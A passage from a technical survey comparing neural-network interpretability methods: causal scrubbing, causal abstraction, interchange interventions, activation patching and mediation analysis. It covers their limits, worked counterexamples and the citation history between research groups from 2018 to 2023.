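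The researchers then let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and let queries and values also use the first layer's output at their own positions. With these changes and a special case for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, the score rose to 86%. A separate report, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes these experiments as roughly equivalent to resampling only the unimportant parts, with one other text for each text scored, so they were simpler than the full recursive procedure. A hypothesis similar to the simplest one also did badly when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it with path patching.

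### Limits that Redwood described

Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that have exactly the same value for a feature. If a component represents a continuous quantity, such as the share of parentheses that are open, the method cannot swap activations between inputs whose values are nearly equal. Redwood Research calls this inconsistent, since its researchers were willing to accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. They had worked on a generalised version that gives swaps graded probabilities, but had not settled how to combine two hypotheses in it.

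The dataset also limits what causal scrubbing can test. For example, testing a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, each followed by a particular surname, requires a second such text to swap with, and the dataset probably doesn't contain one. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which one a component detects.

The more serious problem is that a false hypothesis can pass. Redwood gives two main ways this happens. Suppose some heads add 4 points to the right answer's score and others, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, subtract 1, for a total of 3. An explanation that accounts for only 3 of the 4 points and leaves out the opposing heads also gives 3, so it appears complete.

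Resampling can also remove errors the model really makes. If two error terms are always equal, and each is +1 or −1, their sum is +2 or −2 and the average squared error is 4. Drawing the two terms from different inputs makes them independent, and the average squared error drops to 2. Redwood found an example of this in the parenthesis model. An early version of the hypothesis about head 2.1 scored 77%. When the researchers split the head's input at each position into parts and sampled them separately, the score rose to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should normally score lower. They concluded the gain was not legitimate.

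The appendix uses an invented game to show how far this can go. A model must guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot calculate. In EASY mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" earns nothing. The best policy is to guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, which averages 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

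Under the false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in HARD mode, the algorithm may choose, for a HARD input, any input with the same answer under the hypothesis. Half the time this is an EASY input on which the model happened to guess the required bit, and the scrubbed model gets 10 points. HARD inputs then earn 5 points on average and EASY inputs 0.25, for an overall average of about 2.6, more than ten times what the real model earns.

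As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis, which rules out some of the swaps. If the added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. This solves all the examples above, but the researchers did not know what to do when the adversary rewrites the network in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis. They also suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

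### Tests with known answers

It is hard to tell how often causal scrubbing goes wrong in a real network, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) built small artificial graphs whose workings they knew and compared the scores of correct and incorrect hypotheses.

They first used a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order, and tested all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a loss of 0, against 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, as it should, and the loss for the other orders grew with the number of wrong steps. The three-digit network from the previous section shows why a wrong order raises the loss. Suppose a unit holds $y + z$ and the hypothesis is that it holds $x + y$. On (1, 2, 3), the algorithm may take the unit's value from (3, 0, 9),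 because the first two digits add up to 3 in both. The unit then changes from 5 to 9, and the network adds the 1 and outputs 10 instead of 6.

Their other examples show where causal scrubbing fails. It cannot distinguish two procedures with the same results if the hypothesis treats the procedure as a single node. For example, the hypothesis "this part sorts a list" passes whether the network uses Quicksort or Mergesort. This is harmless as long as researchers remember that the hypothesis doesn't specify the method, but Scheurer and colleagues found that easy to forget when one method of calculating something seems obvious. A commenter pointed out that a hypothesis that spells out the steps of Quicksort would fail on a network that uses Mergesort.

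False hypotheses with different results can also pass, through what they call cancellation. One graph adds up an array whose last element is +1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter. When causal scrubbing resamples that element, there are three possible outcomes:

| Change to the last element | Share of cases | Error |
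|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. In a simpler example, the correct answer is the XOR of two bits (1 if they differ), the model always returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. This example is weaker because shuffled labels also give 0.5, so the percentage of loss recovered is zero divided by zero.

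Both examples need a model that makes many mistakes, since a perfect model can't make up for doing worse on some inputs by doing better on others. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise caution with models that perform poorly on the task, and recommend looking at the loss on each input instead of the average. Redwood's researchers told them they had begun doing this.

Several commenters wanted to compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's. In the array example, this would expose the false hypothesis immediately. Redwood had considered the idea and rejected it because an explanation would then also have to reproduce the model's random errors. To explain an untrained network with random weights, for instance, researchers would have to account for all its meaningless outputs. The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know why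 a model performs well on average may reasonably ignore noise, but a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may matter a great deal on another.

### Redwood's later verdict

An early commenter on the main post worried that causal scrubbing sets the bar too high. One of the method's developers addressed this objection in a comment under the study by Scheurer and colleagues. He argued that if a hypothesis is true, all the replacements it permits should be harmless, so he did not see how a true hypothesis could fail the test. But he regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a test of hypotheses. He now preferred to say that it works out one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which can be correct even when the hypothesis is false.

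This leaves open how to interpret a score between 0% and 100%. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote that he most regretted thinking he knew what these numbers meant. He would have been inclined to regard an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. With the lower scores that Redwood had found, he could not tell whether the explanations were good enough to be useful for alignment or too incomplete to be of any use. He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs on which the model fails.

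In a later review under Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight authors, was more negative about interpretability, though not about the method. He still considered its measure of how much an explanation covers by far the most reasonable one available. But he thought the main contribution was a set of negative results. Induction heads were not the simple circuit that many people had described, and the team got only mediocre results for the indirect object circuit. Redwood gave up interpretability work a few months later, and he was glad it did and wished it had never started that work.

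Shlegeris thought few people had built on causal scrubbing because it is fairly annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he believed they were. He also thought the field cared too little about whether its explanations were faithful, and he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He recommended that researchers who use a model's internals measure success on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements.

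His evidence for this pessimism is limited. It comes mostly from a few explanations of small models, and the low scores could mean either that the hypotheses were poor or that no good ones exist. One respondent to the review agreed that the method was a solid contribution but listed uses that Shlegeris had left out. The respondent had used his own implementation to test published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and found that they held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges, and Erik Jenner was still pursuing closely related research. Even so, the respondent accepted that people were reluctant to adopt causal scrubbing partly because it so consistently gives low scores.

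## Where the methods coincide and where they differ

Causal mediation analysis, causal abstraction, activation patching and causal scrubbing all involve overwriting activations and looking at the output. They can still lead to different conclusions about the same explanation, so similar descriptions do not show that they are the same method. Comparing them requires looking at the operations each one performs, and then at explanations that pass under one method and fail under another.

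### One operation under several names

An interchange intervention on the network is the same operation as a resampling ablation, except that Redwood's researchers always draw the source input at random from the dataset. If a unit in the digit-adding network holds the sum of the first two digits, then with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 9), both operations replace the unit's value of 3 with 9, and the output changes from 6 to 12.

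The prediction depends on the hypothesis being tested. If the unit holds $x + y$, the output should change to 12, but if the unit is irrelevant, the output should stay at 6. The same run therefore supports one hypothesis and refutes the other.

The name "activation patching" causes more confusion. Geiger and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues used it for interchange interventions, Zhang and Nanda also included ablations, and others included arbitrary changes to activations. Geiger and colleagues propose calling any intervention on a network's hidden vectors an activation patch. An interchange intervention would then mean specifically inserting source values, which researchers can do in any causal model, including the high-level one.

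Path patching fits the same scheme once we add the recursive interchange intervention, which inserts a value taken from a run that already contains an intervention. In Wang and colleagues' version, that earlier run is a two-source interchange intervention that sets the sender to its value on the source input and the fixed heads to their values on the base input.

### Mediation as a chain of three variables

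Geiger and colleagues also show that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction. Their high-level model contains only the input $X$, the mediator $Z$ and the output $Y$, and the links between them include the effects of all other activations. Since $X$, $Z$ and $Y$ keep the values they have in the network, this model is always a correct abstraction, and the open question is which arrows it contains.

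The mediator carries the whole effect if the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$:

$$Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x, Z(x)) = Y(x', Z(x')) - Y(x, Z(x))$$

The last term cancels, leaving $Y(x, Z(x')) = Y(x', Z(x'))$. Once the mediator's value is fixed, the rest of the input makes no difference to the output. Equivalently, the model is a chain $X \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ with no direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$, at least for mediator values that some input produces. In the earlier example with $y = x + m + 2xm$, the indirect effect is 1 and the total effect is 4, so the model needs the direct arrow. If the output were $4m$, both effects would be 4 and the model would not need it.

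The equivalence is exact but of little use in the usual case, where a mediator carries part of the effect. No arrow can then be removed from the three-variable model, and a researcher still needs the mediation formulas to calculate the size of each part.

Finding a variable that mediates the whole effect may not explain what that variable represents. In a transformer, the residual stream at all positions after a given layer always carries the whole effect, because the model computes everything later from it. To learn what the residual stream represents, a researcher needs a high-level variable with its own meaning, such as "the sum of the first two digits", and a prediction of the output after each swap.

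### Four standards for one explanation

The closest formal comparison of causal scrubbing with causal abstraction comes from Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. Garriga-alonso was also one of the authors of causal scrubbing. They treat the network and the hypothesis as two graphs and match each variable in the hypothesis to one part of the network. Then they ask which hypotheses pass under each of four standards:

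| Standard | Where researchers intervene | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Full causal abstraction | Network and hypothesis, with any values | Every variable in the hypothesis |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Network and hypothesis, with values from source inputs | The two outputs, for each swap |
| Causal scrubbing | Network only | The network's average result before and after |
| Locally consistent abstraction | One step of the calculation at a time | The result of that step |

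Jenner developed the last of these. Like full causal abstraction, it needs a translation $\tau$ from activations to the values of the hypothesis's variables, which researchers can learn from data. For each variable in the hypothesis, the condition is

$$f_H\big(\tau(v)\big) = \tau\big(f_L(v)\big)$$

where $v$ stands for the values that feed into the matching part of the network, $f_L$ is the rule by which the network calculates that part, and $f_H$ is the rule that the hypothesis gives. A researcher can take one step in the network and translate the result, or translate first and take the step in the hypothesis. This is the commuting condition of causal abstraction, applied to single steps instead of the whole calculation.

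A hypothesis that meets the full condition is also locally consistent and has perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Perfect accuracy does not imply the full condition, because accuracy measures only outputs. Geiger and others had earlier proved that perfect accuracy implies abstraction, but their proof covers only high-level models with a single intermediate variable. Jenner and colleagues suspected that no other implications hold between the four standards, though they had not written out a counterexample for every pair.

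### Swaps that leave the hypothesis unchanged

In an interchange intervention, researchers change values in both the network and the hypothesis and check whether the two outputs still agree. In causal scrubbing, they change values only in the network and use the hypothesis to determine which inputs are interchangeable. They allow only swaps that would leave every variable in the hypothesis unchanged, and check that the network's result stays the same.

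The actual values in the hypothesis therefore do not affect the result of causal scrubbing. Suppose someone claims that the digit-adding network outputs $x + y + z + 100$. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) belong to the same group under this claim, as they do under the correct one, so causal scrubbing permits the same swaps and the hypothesis passes. But its interchange intervention accuracy is 0%, because the network never gives an output above 27. Redwood's researchers would not regard this as a flaw. They do not require the two outputs to be equal, because they want to be able to explain a numerical loss with a hypothesis whose output is only true or false.

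A worse case is a hypothesis with one variable for each part of the network, where each variable stores everything that feeds into that part. Under this hypothesis, the unit for $x + y$ in the digit-adding network stores the pair $(x, y)$, and the output stores $(x, y, z)$. Causal scrubbing may then replace an activation only with one from an input that has the same digits, which changes nothing. Jenner and colleagues point out that such a hypothesis passes whatever the network does.

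They say that the other methods reject the hypothesis. For interchange interventions, this depends on how the researcher writes the last step. As it stands, the hypothesis fails because it outputs a list of digits, while the network outputs a sum. But if the researcher adds a final step that repeats the network's own calculation on the stored digits, the accuracy is 100%. For example, on the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), the hypothesis combines the stored pair (4, 5) with the 3 from the base and gets 12, as does the network. Full causal abstraction and the local test still reject the claim that the unit stores the pair. The unit holds 3 for both (1, 2) and (0, 3), so no translation can recover the pair from it.

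Causal scrubbing also leaves the researcher less freedom than interchange intervention accuracy, which is an average over whatever swaps the researcher chooses. Geiger and colleagues note that if the source input is always the same as the base input, the accuracy is just the share of inputs on which the network and the hypothesis agree, which tests nothing inside the network. Causal scrubbing fixes the choice of swaps, because its sampling rule must preserve how often each important part receives each combination of feature values. A commenter on the comparison considered this an important advantage, since the method determines which interventions to carry out as well as how.

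### Averages and single inputs

Redwood compares average losses, so errors can cancel, as they do in the two examples from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. Interchange interventions give both false hypotheses much lower scores. Under one hypothesis, the last element of an array doesn't matter. Its accuracy is 0%, because the network's output always differs from the sum of the other elements, with or without the extra 2. Under the other, the network returns the second of two bits, when it actually returns the first. Its accuracy is 50%, because the two bits are equal only for the inputs 00 and 11.

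A commenter on that study proposed to take the size of the change in loss on each input and then average these sizes:

$$E\big[\,|\text{loss} - \text{scrubbed loss}|\,\big] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \big|\,E[\text{loss}] - E[\text{scrubbed loss}]\,\big|$$

The new measure works in both cases. In the array example, the loss changes by 2 in half of the runs, so the measure is 1 instead of 0. In the two-bit example, it is 0.5. The commenter suspected that errors could still cancel if opposing causes acted on the same input, but thought this less likely in practice. In the same comment, they called Redwood's written position on the matter "rather controversial even among the authors".

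Redwood Research had a practical reason for comparing averages, besides not wanting to explain noise. In an appendix, it applies causal scrubbing to neurons that represent several features at once, so the features interfere with one another. Suppose a network should output $x_1$ but outputs $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The average squared error is 0.025. Redwood would rewrite the output as $x_1$ plus an error term, claim that only $x_1$ matters, and replace the error term with its value on another random input. The error then falls on a different tenth of the inputs, but the average squared error is still 0.025.

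Comparing single outputs would show that 18% of them had changed. Someone who regards the interference as random noise will prefer to compare averages, because an explanation can then cover what the neuron does well without predicting every mistake. As the appendix notes, Redwood's strategy fails if another part of the network compensates for the interference, because the error term then has structure that matters. The choice between averages and single inputs therefore depends on whether the unexplained part of a network is unstructured, which researchers often don't know in advance.

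### Mixing three inputs

Treeification allows causal scrubbing to combine more inputs in one run than ordinary interchange interventions can. Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which the input A feeds B and C, B feeds C, and both B and C feed the output D. If a researcher overwrites B with its value from one source input and C with its value from another, D no longer depends on the base input. If the researcher overwrites only one of them, D depends on at most two inputs.

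A small network of this shape shows why a third input can matter. The input is 1, 2 or 3, and B copies it. C stores the number it gets from A and the number it gets from B. D outputs 1 if B's number and C's two numbers are all different, and 0 otherwise. In normal operation the three numbers are equal, so the output is always 0. The hypothesis is that the output is 0 whatever B and C hold.

| Intervention, with base input 1 | B as D receives it | C | Output |
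|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| B from input 2 | 2 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| C from input 3 | 1 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| B from input 2, C from input 3 | 2 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| One copy of B from input 2, the other from input 3 | 2 | (1, 3) | 1 |

No ordinary interchange intervention makes the output differ from 0, so the hypothesis has 100% accuracy. Treeification makes the last row possible because the copy of B feeding D can come from a different input than the copy feeding C. If the hypothesis lists B and C as variables whose values don't matter, causal scrubbing draws the three numbers independently. All three are then different in 6 of 27 cases, so the output is 1 in about 22% of runs.

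It is debatable whether this counts against the hypothesis, because no real input makes the output 1. The result also depends on how the researcher writes the hypothesis. If the hypothesis leaves out B and C, Redwood's algorithm takes both from the same random input, so the three numbers are always equal and the hypothesis passes.

The recursive interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues produce the same mixture without a tree. The researcher runs the network on input 1 with B set to its value on input 3, records C's value, which is (1, 3), and inserts it into a run where B has its value from input 2. The theory of causal abstraction therefore already includes the intervention in the last row of the table, although interchange experiments usually leave it out.

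A hypothesis that met the full condition of causal abstraction for every possible setting of the network would also pass causal scrubbing. Each step of the network would agree with the hypothesis whatever values it received, so the agreement would carry through from the inputs to the output, in a tree as well as in the original graph. Jenner and colleagues did not list this implication. Scrubbing can be stricter than abstraction only if researchers limit abstraction to values that some input produces, as they do in practice.

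Treeification also makes causal scrubbing's running time grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer adds its result to what it receives, the number of paths doubles with every layer, and a network with 20 such layers has over a million. An interchange intervention takes only about as long as a few normal runs. The possible combinations of swaps also grow exponentially, but Jenner and colleagues thought a modest sample was plausibly enough. They suggested that causal scrubbing could likewise follow a random part of the tree, but did not know whether it would stay as strict.

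### Invented circuits and missing ones

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing check only the output, so a hypothesis can pass even if it includes computations the network does not perform. In the earlier adding network, an unused neuron holds $x + y$. Someone might hypothesize that the network adds the digits correctly and that this neuron records whether $x$ is prime. Swapping the neuron's value changes neither the network's output nor the output the hypothesis predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and never reaches the neuron.

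The local test detects the mistake because it requires a translation from the neuron's value to "prime" or "not prime". The neuron holds 4 when the first two digits are 2 and 2, and also when they are 1 and 3, but the first digit is prime only in the first case. No translation can map 4 to both answers, so the local test rejects the hypothesis, as does full causal abstraction for the same reason.

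Jenner and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the network and the hypothesis both have a constant output, so the hypothesis can contain any circuit and still pass. Redwood Research's rules permit something close to this. If a model never makes a mistake, its loss is always zero, and Redwood accepts that one could replace the whole calculation with the constant 0 before explaining it. Redwood says causal scrubbing is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it describes a mechanism. A preference for simpler hypotheses would rule out many invented circuits, but Jenner and colleagues did not know whether it would rule out all of them.

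The local test has the opposite weakness. Suppose a network has two copies of its input, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and outputs their average, while the hypothesis is that the output equals $A_1$. The hypothesis is always correct on normal inputs, so it passes if the researcher takes all the values that feed into each step from the same input. But if the input is 2 and the researcher replaces $A_1$ with 8, the network outputs 5, while it should output 8 under the hypothesis. The interchange test and causal scrubbing both reveal that the hypothesis omits $A_2$. The local test does too if the researcher takes $A_1$ and $A_2$ from different inputs, an option that Jenner and colleagues also describe.

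The tests also treat small errors differently. Suppose a calculation doubles any error at each step, and a hypothesis rounds the starting value, making it wrong by one millionth. After 20 steps the error exceeds 1. An interchange test compares the final results and finds a large mismatch, whereas the local test starts each step from the network's own activations, so it finds only small errors, which it adds up. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a simulated double pendulum, a chaotic system, where the network calculates with 64-bit numbers and the hypothesis with 32-bit numbers. Most people would call that hypothesis nearly right, even though its long-run predictions are useless.

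The translation can also be hard to learn. If part of the network holds the input encrypted by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, the claim that it holds the input may be true, but nobody could find the translation that proves it. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because the researcher never has to decode the activation.

### A false explanation of a majority vote

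Early interchange experiments changed one high-level variable at a time. Jenner and colleagues built an example to show what this can miss. A network has five units, each of which checks whether the input $x$ is between 5 and 10. The output is true if at least three units say yes. The false hypothesis assigns different jobs to the units and a different threshold to the vote:

| Units | What they check in the network | What they check in the hypothesis |
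|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $5 \le x \le 10$ | $x \ge 5$ |
| 3 and 4 | $5 \le x \le 10$ | $x \le 10$ |
| 5 | $5 \le x \le 10$ | $5 \le x \le 10$ |
| Output | At least three are true | At least four are true |

The two always agree on normal inputs. If $x$ is between 5 and 10, all five checks succeed under the hypothesis. If $x$ is below 5, only units 3 and 4 succeed, and if $x$ is above 10, only units 1 and 2 do, so neither case reaches the required four votes.

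Changing one unit doesn't change the output of either model. In the network, the other four units all agree, so they still form a majority. In the hypothesis, if the base input is between 5 and 10, the other four checks succeed and the output stays true. Outside that range, at least two of the other four checks fail, so at most three checks succeed and the output stays false. The false hypothesis therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for single swaps.

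Causal scrubbing changes several units in one run. Let the inputs be 1, 7 and 18, each equally likely. The correct average of the output, counting true as 1, is 1/3, since only 7 is in the range. If the reference input is 7, the hypothesis allows the following swaps:

- Units 1 and 2 may take their value from 7 or 18, because both are at least 5. In the network, each is then true with probability 1/2.
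- Units 3 and 4 may take their value from 1 or 7, because both are at most 10. Each is again true with probability 1/2.
- Unit 5 must take its value from 7, so it is true.

The output is true if at least two of the first four units are, which happens in 11 of 16 equally likely cases. If the reference input is 1, units 1 and 2 can only take their value from 1, and unit 5 can take its value from 1 or 18, so all three are false and the output is false. The same holds for 18, with units 3 and 4 in place of 1 and 2. The scrubbed average is therefore

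$$\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{11}{16} = \tfrac{11}{48} \approx 0.23$$

This is well below 1/3, so the hypothesis fails.

Interchange interventions on two variables also expose it. With 7 as the base, a researcher can set units 1 and 2 to their values on input 1. Three checks then succeed, so the hypothesis predicts an output of false, but the network still has a majority and outputs true. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows any number of sources and target variables, so the example counts against the early experiments and not against causal abstraction.

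### Causal scrubbing inside the theory

Geiger and colleagues include causal scrubbing among the methods that causal abstraction can describe, but in an unexpected way. One might expect the high-level model to be the hypothesis $H$ that the researcher wants to test. They instead use a separate model, which they call $H^*$, with three variables. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $Z$ is a switch that is 0 when the network runs normally and 1 when someone has scrubbed it:

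$$Y = \begin{cases} \text{the network's normal output on } X & \text{if } Z = 0 \\ \text{the behaviour to be explained, on input } X & \text{if } Z = 1 \end{cases}$$

Every scrubbing run, whichever activations it replaces, corresponds to the same high-level intervention, setting the switch $Z$ to 1. Scrubbing tests the claim that the behaviour survives this intervention. A model of the same shape describes ordinary ablations, where $Z$ indicates whether part of the network has been removed. In both models $X$ and $Z$ are separate causes of $Y$, whereas in mediation analysis $Z$ lies between $X$ and $Y$.

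Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis $H$ only to choose source inputs and never intervenes on it. An intervention on the network therefore has no counterpart in $H$, so the commuting condition cannot be applied and $H$ cannot serve as the high-level model in causal abstraction. A perfect score shows that $H^*$ is correct, i.e. that the network keeps its behaviour under the swaps that $H$ permits, but not that $H$ is an abstraction of the network. For example, if $H$ merely carries the input along, the permitted swaps change nothing, so $H^*$ is true of any network.

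The formal version also differs from Redwood's method in two details that can change the result. One is the score. Geiger and colleagues use the share of runs in which the scrubbed output equals the expected output. This is not equivalent to Redwood's measure of how much performance the network keeps, although they say it is. In the array example, the output is unchanged only in the half of the runs where the last element keeps its value, so their score is 50%, while Redwood's measure, the loss recovered, is 100%.

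Causal abstraction theory can accommodate Redwood's score with a different choice of measure. Its general definition of approximate abstraction allows any function that assigns a number to a pair of states and any statistic that summarises those numbers. If the function is the scrubbed loss minus the normal loss, keeping the sign, and the statistic is the average, the result is the difference between the two average losses. Errors can then cancel just as they do in Redwood's version.

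The algorithms also differ in how they treat unimportant activations. Redwood's draws all the unimportant inputs to a given node from one random example, whereas Geiger and colleagues' draws a new example for each. Suppose a node receives two activations $R$ and $S$ that are always equal, and adds $R - S$ to its result. The hypothesis that $R$ and $S$ together don't matter is correct, because the difference is always 0. Redwood's sampling preserves the difference, so the hypothesis passes. With separate examples, $R$ might be 7 and $S$ 2, which changes the result by 5, so the hypothesis fails.

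Redwood Research had considered separate sampling, and called both separate and joint sampling reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. It did not make separate sampling the default, partly because the result would depend on how a researcher divides the network into nodes. In this example, treating the pair $(R, S)$ as one node would result in joint sampling.

### How many of the differences are accidents

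Several of these differences disappear with small changes. Researchers can swap many variables at once in an interchange experiment. If the hypothesis gives a simplified output, they can add a last step to the network that simplifies its output in the same way. Jenner considered the algorithms largely historical accidents whose components researchers could combine freely. For example, the choice between averages and single inputs doesn't depend on whether one treeifies the network. The one real constraint he saw was that the local test needs explicit translations, because it compares values inside the network.

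The commenter who had used causal scrubbing did not consider the ban on changing the hypothesis essential to the method, only something nobody had got around to extending. The commenter also thought that treeification allows more precise hypotheses rather than making the method stricter. For instance, a researcher can hypothesize that a head in the first layer matters only to one particular head in the second. With the normal graph, a researcher can say only that the first head matters or that it doesn't.

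Jenner and the commenter disagreed more about rewriting the network. Causal scrubbing encourages rewriting because it gives no special status to the usual division into heads and layers. Jenner doubted that a hypothesis still makes a precise claim about the original computation if any rewrite with the same outputs is allowed. A table listing the output for each input would then be as good a starting point as the network itself. The commenter agreed that some uses call for limits on rewriting, but saw the graph mainly as an aid to reasoning about behaviour.

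If interchange interventions can nest swaps and cover several variables at once, and both methods use the same measure of success, each causal scrubbing run is a restricted kind of interchange intervention, chosen so that the hypothesis predicts no change. Causal abstraction still requires the hypothesis to predict the results of changes, while causal scrubbing only requires it to say which changes are harmless. A passing score therefore means something different in each method, but the difference is much smaller than their separate vocabularies suggest.

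All the disagreements described here come from constructed examples. Jenner and colleagues thought the methods would probably often give similar results in practice, but did not test this on trained networks. They also did not conclude that researchers should require a hypothesis to pass every test. A stricter standard makes acceptable explanations larger and harder to find, and nobody had shown that explanations that meet it hold up better on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who plan to edit activations need to know the effects of interventions, including those that produce states no input would. But an explanation of normal behaviour that is used to detect abnormal behaviour needs to fail on abnormal inputs, and a test that required it to cover every mechanism in the network could defeat that purpose.

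## Who knew and cited what, 2018 to early 2023

The references, an early draft and a few public comments show some of what the developers of activation patching and causal scrubbing had read, which a technical comparison cannot. What they show differs between the two methods.

### Interventions before the familiar names

Researchers were changing the hidden states of language models before anyone treated those states as mediators. Vig and colleagues list the earlier work in their article. In 2018, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and carry a running state from each word to the next. They wanted to know how such a network keeps track of whether a verb should be singular or plural. They trained a probe on the network's hidden state and then used the probe's gradient to adjust that state:

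$$h' = h - \eta \, \nabla_h L_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's error and $\eta$ is the step size. The network then continued from $h'$ instead of $h$, and the researchers checked how this affected its choice of verb.

Two studies from 2020 changed the representations in other ways. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a kind of linguistic information from a transformer's hidden states and measured the effect on its word predictions. Feder, Oved and colleagues trained a language model on an extra task that worked against a chosen concept, so they could study the model with a "counterfactual" representation of that concept. This training changes the weights, whereas the other two methods change only the activations.

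All of these are interventions, but none is activation patching, in which the new value comes from the same network's run on another input. Giulianelli and colleagues got the new hidden state from a probe, and Elazar and colleagues got it by deleting information from the old one. Vig and colleagues and the Stanford group around Atticus Geiger both used values from another run in 2020.

Vig and colleagues credit Zhao and Hastie (2019) with using mediation analysis earlier to interpret simple black-box models. Zhao and Hastie calculated only total effects and controlled direct effects. Vig and colleagues needed natural direct and indirect effects, because they wanted to know how much of an effect runs through a given neuron or attention head. They described mediation analysis as unexplored for deep language models.

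They deliberately applied a known method to a new subject. They cite Pearl, Robins and Greenland, and a 2003 paper by Robins, and explain the method with Pearl's example of the drug and the aspirin. One of the nine authors, Daniel Nevo of Tel Aviv University, is a statistician. The longer version of the article also has more on the causality literature than the conference paper, which they list as one of their four additions.

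### Two academic groups in the same year

Geiger, Richardson and Potts also published their first interchange interventions in 2020. They used the same operation as Vig and colleagues, but to test whether BERT follows a particular algorithm, and they had no formal theory for it yet. The two groups seem to have arrived at the operation separately, which suggests that people working on this problem find it readily. Vig and colleagues' review of causal approaches to language models mentions the three studies by Giulianelli, Elazar, Feder and their colleagues, but not the paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. The omission is understandable because the two papers came out in the same year.

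The theory behind the Stanford method came a year later. The Stanford AI Lab blog post *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the 2020 experiments as an early version of causal abstraction analysis. It credits Beckers and Halpern with the proposals that Geiger's 2021 and 2022 papers built on, and also mentions earlier work by Chalupka and Rubenstein.

By late 2022, anyone who searched for ways to test a high-level hypothesis against a neural network would have had a fair chance of finding this line of research, and the blog post required no knowledge of the causality literature. The Stanford researchers listed five papers from 2020 to 2022, which covered language, computer vision and instructions tied to a visual setting. Li, Nye and Andreas, who were outside the group, had used the method in 2021 to look for implicit representations of meaning in language models.

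### What the work of 2022 credited

Meng and colleagues knew they were adapting mediation analysis when they named their method causal tracing. They cite Pearl's definitions and call the quantity they measure an indirect effect. Their co-author Yonatan Belinkov was also one of the three lead authors of the gender bias study.

Redwood Research's references lead elsewhere. An early draft of causal scrubbing survives, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. It contains an invitation to apply to one of Redwood's programmes by 8 November, so it predates the post of 3 December 2022 by at least a few weeks. The section on related work covers the same three subjects in both versions:

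1. Ablation studies. Redwood cites Nanda and Lieberum's forum post on how a small network learns modular addition, Anthropic's article on induction heads, and the work by Wang and colleagues on indirect objects. It describes causal scrubbing as a general form of "ablate, then measure".
2. Causal tracing. Redwood says that both methods patch activations, but objects to the noise in causal tracing. Noise can put the model into states it never meets in normal use, and it may have no effect at all if the activation is much larger than the noise.
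3. Heuristic explanations. This was work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment organisation, on arguments that are weaker than proofs. A proof is final, whereas a later argument can overturn a heuristic one. Redwood regards explanations of neural networks as arguments of the second kind.

Neither version of the section mentions Geiger, causal abstraction or mediation analysis. Most of the work it cites comes from the alignment community or from companies close to it. The main exception is the paper by Meng and colleagues, which cites Pearl and so is the closest link to the statisticians.

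In the acknowledgements, Redwood's authors write that work by Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien on indirect objects strongly inspired causal scrubbing, and they thank Paul Christiano and Mark Xu for their ideas about heuristic arguments. Several outsiders commented on drafts, including Jacob Steinhardt, Stephen Casper and, by the time of the post, Neel Nanda. If any of them pointed out the Stanford papers, the published text does not reflect it.

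The authors revised the section between the draft and the post. The draft contrasts causal tracing with causal scrubbing by what each does to the network. The post adds that causal scrubbing solves a different problem, because it tests hypotheses about a whole network. The authors had therefore reconsidered how their method related to similar ones, but they still left out the most similar one.

One change of wording may reflect what Chan and colleagues had read. After the first example of a permitted swap, they write in the draft that the hypothesis allows many other "interchanges", but in the post they write "activation replacements". The Stanford group also uses "interchange", but it is an ordinary English word for a swap, so this is very weak evidence that Chan and colleagues took it from them.

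The main works and the links between them are:

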